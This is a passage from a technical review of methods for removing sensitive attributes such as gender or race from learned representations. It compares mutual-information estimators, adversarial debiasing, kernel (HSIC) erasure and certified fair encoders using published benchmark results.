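Foresti and colleagues compared neural estimators with older methods and found that each broad class of estimator did best in some settings. KSG, an older method that uses the distances between neighbouring data points, did best on low-dimensional data and needed little computation. MINDE, which uses diffusion models (networks trained to remove noise), did best with high dimensions and large amounts of information, but needed the most samples. The table gives the errors in nats for pairs of images from the same class. The short vectors are an image network's summaries of colour photographs, and the raw images are handwritten digits.

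| Estimator | 16 numbers, true value 0.5 | 512 numbers, true value 0.5 | 784 raw pixels, true value 0.5 | 784 raw pixels, true value 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINE | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| NWJ | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 1.36 |
| InfoNCE | 0.01 | 0.03 | too slow | too slow |
| KSG | 0.00 | too slow | too slow | too slow |
| MINDE (conditional version) | 0.14 | unstable | 0.18 | 0.51 |

On raw pixels, MINE was off by about half of the true 0.5 nats, while on the short vectors it was almost exact. Foresti and colleagues conclude that compressing the data first helps even neural estimators, which should in theory learn the compression themselves. A bank's representation is already compressed, but this gives less assurance of an accurate estimate because adversarial training pushes the encoder to obscure the attribute, whereas an image network is trained to bring out what a photograph shows.

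The errors at a true value of zero matter most for an audit. MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE were correct to two decimals in every test they finished. MINDE was off by 0.06 to 0.07 nats, so an auditor couldn't tell a real leak of 0.07 nats from its ordinary error. By the square-root bound, a leak of that size could allow an approval gap of up to 37 percentage points between two equally large groups.

Some leaks are hard for almost any estimator to measure. Foresti and colleagues built a channel in which one uninformative outcome occurs most of the time and the informative outcomes are rare. The log density ratio then varies greatly from case to case, and the estimators typically failed to learn its most variable parts. A representation that reveals the gender of one applicant in a hundred may pose a similar problem.

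### Overfitting and checks against it

Researchers often test estimators on unlimited new data. Abdelaleem and colleagues tested them with as few as 256 pairs of vectors, each with 500 coordinates. The vectors depended on each other only through ten hidden variables, and the true mutual information was 4 bits. During training, the estimate on held-out pairs rose briefly and then collapsed, while the estimate on the training pairs kept rising. Nothing marked the point where the training estimate passed the true value.

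The proposed method stops training where the held-out estimate peaks and reports the training estimate from that moment. To correct for sample size, it then splits the data into two parts, three parts and so on up to ten, and repeats the estimate on each part. If the average estimate changes linearly as the parts get smaller, the method extrapolates to an infinitely large sample. Otherwise, it reports that estimation has failed.

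With 256 pairs, this procedure came very close to 4 bits. On 16,384 pairs of handwritten digits, with one digit in each pair obscured by noise, it gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits, against a true value of about 3.3. One task in a standard collection of 40 artificial tasks uses Gaussians with 50 coordinates on each side and has a true value of 1.62 nats. Plain InfoNCE gave 1.40 nats on this task, and the new procedure gave 1.60 ± 0.03.

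The good results depend on having few hidden variables. When the researchers spread the same 4 bits over 500 hidden variables, each carried only 0.008 bits, and the estimate stayed far below 4 bits even with about 100,000 samples. An encoder that spread traces of gender over hundreds of coordinates could leak it in this way. The straight-line check doesn't rule out a weak critic either. Abdelaleem and colleagues warn that if the critic's class is too restricted, the estimate may be wrong even when the line is straight. A linear discriminator has this problem when two groups have equal means but different spreads.

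Reporting the training estimate also weakens the case for a leak, because that estimate could exceed the true mutual information. It never did so significantly in the experiments by Abdelaleem and colleagues, but it might on other datasets. A discriminator's loss on new cases, by contrast, gives a lower bound on the true value.

### Learning to estimate, and estimating by removing noise

Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *MIST*, estimate mutual information with a trained network instead of a formula. They generated 625,000 artificial datasets with known mutual information and trained the network to take a whole dataset as input and output the value. The trained network needs no further fitting for a new dataset.

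Gritsai and colleagues made their tests deliberately hard, with 10 to 500 cases per dataset, up to 32 dimensions and true values up to about 40 nats. On datasets of 300 to 500 cases from families of distributions that their network had seen in training, its root-mean-square error was about 0.5 nats, compared with 5.2 for KSG. On unseen families, the error was 3.0 nats for the network and 6.6 for KSG. The very large true values probably account for much of this error, but an error of 3 nats is too large for judging an attribute that can leak at most 0.693 nats. Gritsai and colleagues also say that discrete distributions may be difficult for their network.

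A second version of the network outputs a range instead of a single value. The true value was above the upper limit of this range in 4.3% of cases for families seen in training and 27.5% for unseen families. Any claim that a representation leaks at most a given amount depends on that upper limit. The network roughly passed Song and Ermon's independence check but failed their other two checks.

Yu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *MMG*, use diffusion models in a different way from MINDE. They add random noise to R and train a network to restore the original, sometimes telling it the attribute and sometimes not. If knowing an applicant's gender makes the restoration more accurate, R must carry information about gender. The relation is exact for the best possible networks:

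I(R;Z) = ½ ∫ [error without Z − error with Z] dγ.

Each error is the average squared distance between the restored vector and the original. The signal-to-noise ratio γ ranges from zero to infinity.

On the same 40 tasks, the best version of MMG succeeded on 39, compared with 35 for MINDE, after training on 100,000 samples per task. It also passed all three consistency checks on handwritten digits. However, the main comparison gives estimates to only one decimal place, which is too coarse to detect a leak of 0.01 nats. The method can also be noisy on data with extreme values. In a more detailed comparison of two other versions, the better one estimated 0.49 nats on average for one such distribution, whose true value was 0.29, with a standard deviation of 0.65 between runs.

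Yu and colleagues acknowledge that MMG gives neither an upper nor a lower bound, because an imperfect network can inflate either of the two errors in the formula. Their most successful version replaces the difference between the errors with the squared distance between the two restorations, which is more stable and can't be negative. But if R and Z are independent, any disagreement between the two imperfect restorations still counts as information, so the estimate can be slightly positive when there is no leak.

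### An encoder trained against the estimator

All these accuracy tests keep the data fixed while the estimator runs. But an encoder trained to lower the estimate can do so by increasing the estimator's error, as in the inverted-bit example. An average error of 0.02 nats on a benchmark therefore does not limit the error on a representation trained to have a low estimate. The same is true of learned upper bounds such as CLUB.

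Song and Ermon concluded from the failed consistency checks that optimising these estimators does not necessarily optimise mutual information. Gritsai and colleagues tried their network as a training objective. They generated 32 features, two of which determined the outcome, and adjusted a weight for each feature to raise the estimated information about the outcome. The network identified the two features more reliably than KSG or MINE. This result may not carry over to an encoder trained to lower the estimate, because such an encoder is rewarded for hiding information rather than finding it. Gritsai and colleagues describe the reliability of estimators during optimisation as an open problem.

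Even a new estimator, trained after the encoder is frozen, may miss information that remains in R. An auditor can test the estimator's sensitivity by adding a leak of known size. The auditor tosses a fair coin for each applicant, adds a coordinate to R that matches the coin 60% of the time, and scrambles the longer vector with a reversible transformation. The scrambled vector carries 0.020 nats of information about the coin. An estimator that reports zero is not sensitive enough to certify that R leaks less than that. Detecting the coin is weaker evidence that the estimator would detect a real leak of the same size, because no encoder has been trained to hide the coin.

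## Comparisons of adversarial training with other ways to remove dependence

Hiding an attribute usually lowers accuracy on the main task, so leakage alone isn't enough to rank the methods. Researchers run several methods on the same data and compare their task accuracy at equal leakage, or at an equal gap in approval rates. Most methods have a setting like λ that controls this tradeoff, and varying it gives a curve of accuracy against leakage. A method whose curve lies above another's at every level of leakage is better on that dataset. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much leakage is acceptable.

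The result of a comparison can depend on the choice of attacker. Akbari and colleagues trained a network with four hidden layers to hide gender in vectors computed from short biographies. Neural-network attackers performed at chance on its output, but a support vector classifier identified gender correctly about 80% of the time. After the researchers compressed the output to fewer coordinates, the neural networks did as well as the support vector classifier. The original output therefore contained the information, but in a form that was hard to learn from. A comparison that used only neural attackers on the uncompressed vectors would have scored this network as perfect at hiding gender.

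The data matter as much as the method. On tweets where race and sentiment were unrelated, Akbari and colleagues removed information about race until attackers were right only 55% of the time, and sentiment accuracy fell from 75.4% to 74.5%. In another version of the data, African-American English made up 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones, and the same degree of erasure lowered sentiment accuracy from 72.4% to 57.8%. They attribute this larger drop to the skewed sample, which biases their estimate of dependence. But any method would cause part of the drop. If happy and sad tweets are equally common and the test data contain the same link between race and sentiment, a classifier that is independent of race can be right at most 70% of the time.

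### Adversarial debiasing with clean and altered labels

In 2020, Roh and colleagues compared FR-Train with several other methods, including Zhang and colleagues' adversarial debiasing, Fairness Constraints, and Label Bias Correction. In adversarial debiasing, the discriminator receives the model's prediction. Fairness Constraints adds a penalty for differences between the groups' predictions, and Label Bias Correction repeatedly reweights the training examples.

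Roh and colleagues used 2,000 artificial examples and two real datasets, COMPAS, with 7,214 defendants, and a census dataset with 45,222 people. The attribute was sex in both real datasets. They flipped 10% of the training labels, all in one group, choosing the flips that would hurt accuracy most. The table shows percent accuracy on clean test data. The number in brackets is the lower of the two groups' approval rates divided by the higher, which is 1 under parity. They tuned the fairness methods to a ratio of around 0.8 where they could.

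| | Artificial, clean | Artificial, flipped | COMPAS, clean | COMPAS, flipped | Census, clean | Census, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no fairness | 88.5 (0.41) | 81.9 (0.45) | 67.4 (0.47) | 63.1 (0.45) | 84.7 (0.33) | 81.9 (0.19) |
| Fairness Constraints | 80.6 (0.82) | 76.0 (0.83) | 68.2 (0.78) | 61.2 (0.79) | 82.6 (0.83) | 80.1 (0.74) |
| Label Bias Correction | 76.0 (0.82) | 71.5 (0.83) | 67.1 (0.87) | 67.1 (0.84) | 82.5 (0.83) | 79.2 (0.76) |
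| Adversarial debiasing | 81.1 (0.81) | 76.9 (0.83) | 68.0 (0.85) | 57.0 (0.81) | 76.7 (0.85) | 56.3 (0.76) |
| FR-Train | 80.7 (0.82) | 81.4 (0.83) | 67.6 (0.84) | 67.0 (0.85) | 82.4 (0.83) | 80.9 (0.85) |

With clean labels, adversarial debiasing was about as good as the other methods on two datasets and six points worse on the census data. Adversarial training itself can't be the reason, because FR-Train also has a fairness discriminator and reached 82.4%. FR-Train omits the projection step of adversarial debiasing, which had made training less stable, and adds a second discriminator and example weights. The census results don't show which of these changes helped. When Roh and colleagues switched off the second discriminator on COMPAS, accuracy was 67.8% with clean labels and 58.0% with flipped ones. This was close to adversarial debiasing, so the projection step made little difference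 there.

With flipped labels, FR-Train had a small set of examples with trustworthy labels, which the methods in the table lacked. Roh and colleagues therefore also gave the three fairness methods example weights learned from that set. This raised the accuracy of adversarial debiasing on the census data from 56.3% to 64.7%, but it lowered the accuracy of Fairness Constraints on the artificial data from 76.0% to 52.9%. For the real datasets, the trustworthy labels came from paid online workers, whose averaged answers were about as accurate as a trained logistic regression.

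The table also slightly overstates FR-Train's accuracy. When Roh and colleagues repeated the FR-Train runs on flipped labels with ten random seeds, the average accuracies were 80.5%, 65.3% and 79.6%, all lower than in the table. The COMPAS average of 65.3% is below the 67.1% of Label Bias Correction.

These experiments don't depend on the strength of an attacker, because computing the approval ratio only requires counting decisions. The counts for FR-Train on the census data with flipped labels imply that the decision carried about 0.0006 nats of information about sex. The same counts show that this near-parity in approvals came with a large violation of equalized odds, because the model identified 71% of the women who had a high income but only 37% of the men who did. The experiments don't measure what the model's internal representation reveals.

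### Penalising an estimate of the information

Some methods replace the discriminator's loss with a different estimate of mutual information. Colombo, Clavel and Piantanida (2021), in *A Novel Estimator of Mutual Information for Learning to Disentangle Textual Representations*, start from a discriminator q and add a correction for its imperfection:

I(R;Z) ≤ −E[log q̄(Z)] − loss(q) + gap(q).

Here q̄(z) is the average probability that q assigns to the attribute value z. The loss minus the gap equals H(Z | R) for any q. So if the gap is known, the bound exceeds the true mutual information only to the extent that q̄ differs from the attribute's real frequencies. A second version replaces the gap, which is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, with a Rényi divergence, which is at least as large for the settings used.

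An engineer can't observe the gap, so Colombo and colleagues estimate it with another classifier, which learns to distinguish real attribute values from values drawn from q. In the example of the inverted bit, the formula gives the correct 0.368 nats after the inversion if this second classifier is up to date. If it is as outdated as the discriminator, it still estimates a gap of zero and the formula gives −1.390 nats, the same wrong answer as before. Colombo and colleagues acknowledge that the estimated version may not be a true upper bound. They describe the method as free of adversarial training, but the encoder is still trained to lower a number that depends on classifiers trained alongside it.

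They tested it on the tweets with race labels that Elazar and Goldberg had used, training a new classifier on each finished representation. Adversarial training failed for λ above 5, as it had for Elazar and Goldberg. Both versions of the new penalty reduced the attacker to chance in the mention task and lowered task accuracy by about 5%. With CLUB, the learned upper bound based on matched and shuffled pairs, either the attacker was right about 60% of the time and task performance barely fell, or the attacker fell to about 50% and the representation kept few features useful for the task.

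Adversarial training was even more fragile when the attribute had more values. On restaurant reviews in five categories, where the model had to regenerate the text, it broke down at λ = 0.01, while the new penalties kept working. The log loss has no upper limit, so an encoder can keep lowering its own objective by making the discriminator more confidently wrong, and with a large λ this outweighs the task. Mutual information, by contrast, can't exceed the attribute's entropy. The output entropy that Roy and Boddeti maximise is also bounded, but Colombo and colleagues compared the new penalties only with the log-loss version of adversarial training. Their result is therefore good evidence against the log-loss objective, but weaker evidence against discriminators in general.

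In the same year, Ragonesi, Volpi and colleagues used the neural estimator MINE as the penalty in *Learning Unbiased Representations via Mutual Information Backpropagation*. They wanted to stop image classifiers from relying on a misleading cue, such as a colour that matches the correct class in the training data but not afterwards. They update the estimator several times before each encoder step and argue that this is safe because the estimator doesn't compete with the encoder. A discriminator trained to convergence, they say, would leave the encoder with gradients close to zero.

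That contrast is doubtful for an attribute with a few values. MINE's network raises its estimate while the encoder lowers it, which is the same two-sided problem, as Ragonesi and colleagues partly concede. If R determines the attribute completely, the true mutual information stays at its maximum under small changes to R, so a perfect estimator would also give the encoder a gradient of zero. Any practical advantage must come from the extra updates or from imperfections in the estimator that happen to help.

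Ragonesi and colleagues report classification performance comparable or superior to that of earlier methods, which is a success by the standard of domain adaptation. They also propose choosing the trained model with the lowest estimated mutual information, because validation data often contain the same misleading cue as the training data. This rule is practical, but it can select a model whose leakage the estimator has missed.

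### A kernel measure of dependence

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Arthur Gretton and colleagues introduced in 2005, requires no trained discriminator. It compares two kinds of similarity. For each pair of applicants i and j, a Gaussian kernel measures how close their representations are,

K_ij = exp(−‖r_i − r_j‖² / 2s²),

where s is the kernel's width. A second kernel L_ij is 1 if the two have the same gender and 0 otherwise. If applicants of the same gender tend to have more similar representations, K and L rise and fall together. The estimate from n applicants is

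HSIC = trace(KHLH) / n²,

where the matrix H subtracts the row and column averages.

With a linear kernel, HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances between the coordinates of R and the attribute Z. This sum is zero whenever the group means are equal, so it misses the same leaks as a linear classifier. The Gaussian kernel is one of the characteristic kernels, for which the population value of HSIC is zero exactly when R and Z are independent. The formula accounts for every function the kernel allows, so there is no inner classifier to retrain as the encoder changes.

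A small HSIC does not imply a small leak, however. Take the earlier example in which men's and women's vectors had the same mean but standard deviations of 1 and 3. The mutual information is 0.326 nats, but HSIC depends on the width of the kernel:

| Kernel width s | HSIC |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0004 |
| 2 | 0.035 |
| 20 | 0.0001 |

With a narrow kernel, almost all pairs look completely different, and with a wide one they all look alike. At a width of 0.1, the estimate from 1,000 applicants would average about 0.0005 even if R and gender were independent, which is more than the true value. At a fixed width, an encoder can lower HSIC without removing any information by shrinking its output until all pairs look alike. Practical methods therefore rescale the vectors and set the width from the typical distance between them.

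### Erasing gender from biographies

Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, lowers HSIC in stages. In each stage, an encoder learns to reduce the dependence between its output and the attribute while keeping a high HSIC with the original vectors and, if available, the task labels. A second step selects functions of the output that are related to the information worth keeping but uncorrelated with the attribute. The next stage starts from those functions. Single encoders trained without these stages stopped improving before they had removed all the information about gender.

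Bias in Bios is a collection of biographies labelled with gender and one of 28 professions. Always guessing "male" is right 53.7% of the time. Obliviator brought attackers' accuracy at predicting gender close to that level on vectors from the language model BERT. The best of the earlier methods left gender accuracy 8 points above chance on ordinary BERT vectors and 14 points above it when BERT had been trained further on the professions. The earlier methods tested on the further-trained BERT included an adversarial one, Adversarial Scrubbing. Erasure also reduced the typical gap between men and women in the same profession in how often a classifier recognised their profession, from 15.7 to 4.6 percentage points.

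*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) also uses HSIC to remove the attribute but preserves the useful information differently. An encoder turns the original vector R into an edited vector R′, and a decoder reconstructs R from R′ and the attribute Z. Because the decoder receives Z separately, R′ doesn't need to contain it, as in Moyer and colleagues' upper bound. The training loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a weight times HSIC(R′,Z).

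Their main theorem assumes that R is generated from the attribute Z and some remaining information U, that different combinations always give different vectors, and that U is independent of Z. If reconstruction is perfect and R′ is independent of Z, then

I(R;R′) = H(R | Z) = H(U).

Because R′ is computed from R, the information it carries about R equals its information about Z plus its information about R given Z. The first term is zero by independence. The second is H(R | Z) − H(R | R′,Z), and perfect reconstruction makes the subtracted term zero. No other encoder whose output is independent of Z can keep more information about R.

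The theorem thus guarantees that nothing useful is lost, but it assumes that the attribute has been removed. Its assumption about U is also strong, and fails whenever some professions are more common among women than among men. In a simulation, Simai and colleagues gradually strengthened the link between the attribute and one of three hidden quantities. The attacker stayed at chance, while the encoder discarded more and more of the linked quantity and preserved the other two.

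They compared profession accuracy on Bias in Bios at similar levels of gender leakage, using vectors from four language models. The Obliviator figures include the versions with and without profession labels.

| Language model | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, autoencoder | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
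| DeepSeek | about 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA | about 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

The gains are large. On BERT, profession accuracy is 80.5% with the unedited vectors, so the autoencoder loses about 6 points, while Obliviator loses about 20 or more. But in the LLaMA result, gender can still be predicted with accuracy nine points above chance. Simai and colleagues also report the best of five training runs for every method, judged partly by leakage, so a user who trains once should expect somewhat worse results.

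Their speed comparison shows that a rival method's running time can depend heavily on who runs it. They report about 1,500 seconds for Obliviator on the BERT biographies and 550 seconds for their own method. Akbari and colleagues had reported that Obliviator reached chance level on those biographies in 483 seconds, with their own settings and on an older processor.

Simai and colleagues also tested directly for remaining dependence. On the tweets with race labels, they computed HSIC for the edited vectors, then shuffled the labels 500 times to see what values chance would produce. With samples of 1,000 tweets, the test never detected dependence. With 5,000, it did so in 13 of 20 samples for the mention task and 10 of 20 for sentiment, where chance would give about one. So the edited vectors are not independent of race, and the theorem's main condition fails on these data. The leak is small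 but usable, since a nearest-neighbour attacker was right 57.3% of the time in the mention task, compared with 52.9% for a four-layer neural network.

### Testing the finished encoder with an adversary

*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) uses an adversary to test an encoder. The user of its method, FRG, chooses a limit ε on the approval gap and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, FRG either returns an encoder that keeps the gap at or below ε for every later decision rule, or returns no encoder.

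FRG sets aside part of the data and uses the rest to train one candidate encoder. It then trains an adversary to predict the attribute from the candidate's output and applies this adversary to the data set aside. FRG treats the adversary's guesses as approvals and computes a confidence interval for the gap in approval rates between the groups. It accepts the encoder only if the whole interval lies within ε of zero. If the test fails, FRG does not try a second candidate, because repeated attempts would eventually pass by luck. A small ε requires a lot of data. When the adversary gives each answer half the time, certifying a gap of at most 4 percentage points with δ = 0.1 takes about 850 people from each group, even if the observed gap is zero.

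The guarantee assumes that the cases are independent draws from the population on which the encoder will be used, that the sample is large enough for the interval's normal approximation, and that the adversary is the best possible one. Nobody can verify the last assumption, and if another classifier could produce a larger gap than the trained adversary does, the test may certify an unfair encoder. An adversary trained for plain accuracy would also be the wrong one when the attribute is rare. In the example of applicants with a disability, the most accurate classifier always predicts "no disability" and produces no gap, although approving only the first group of applicants would produce a gap of 44 points.

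The guaranteed probability covers all runs, including those that return no encoder. If FRG returned an encoder in only one run out of ten, all of those encoders could be unfair without violating a 90% guarantee. In the experiments, FRG returned an encoder at least 90% of the time, so this was not a concern.

Those experiments used census, income and health data, with 20 training runs per setting and δ = 0.1. FRG stayed within the limit in at least 90% of runs, including when the later task was to predict the attribute itself. Twenty runs give only a rough check, since even a method that never failed in 20 could have a true failure rate of 14%. The adversarially trained encoder of Madras and colleagues often exceeded the limit on test data after meeting it on validation data, as did two methods that limit estimates of mutual information. Moyer and colleagues' upper bound did better, usually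 keeping the gap within the limit on the census and health data, but its predictions were less accurate than FRG's, and it failed more often when the later task was to predict the attribute.

This comparison favours FRG because only one of its rivals, FARE, came with a statistical guarantee. FARE restricts the encoder to a finite set of outputs, which makes the best adversary much easier to identify, but FARE's certified limits were often several times larger than the ε the user wanted. FRG's test would work equally well on an encoder from adversarial training, since the guarantee doesn't depend on how the encoder was produced. FRG also updates an adversary after every change to the encoder when it searches for a candidate.

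### Whether to keep the discriminator

The advantages of adversarial training are mainly practical. A discriminator can be any network that suits the data, and it learns which features of R matter, whereas a kernel fixes in advance what counts as similar. Adversarial training also works with small batches, whereas Simai and colleagues used batches of 16,384 vectors. An exact kernel matrix for a batch that size has 268 million entries, so they used a random approximation, as did Akbari and colleagues. Adversarial training is also easy to include when training a large network from the start, while Obliviator and the autoencoder edit vectors that an existing model has computed. It does not always leave large leaks, as TEMPER showed, though shortening the vectors accounted for much of TEMPER's protection.

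However, adversarial training is unstable at high λ, and new attackers keep finding leaks. Kernel penalties remove one cause of both problems because no discriminator has to keep pace with the encoder. Stochastic data substitution, which also needs no discriminator, protected the motion-sensor recordings far better than six adversarial methods. The evidence therefore favours replacing the discriminator, at least during training, when the vectors have already been computed and the attribute has a few values.

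The size of the advantage is uncertain. Akbari and colleagues tested adversarial training only as a way of retraining BERT, and Simai and colleagues did not include it. A fair test would run adversarial training on the same frozen vectors as the other methods, with the same tuning effort and a bounded objective such as output entropy, then attack all the results with the same set of classifiers. The case for replacing adversarial training is weaker in domain adaptation, where a leak does no harm unless it reduces accuracy on the target data.
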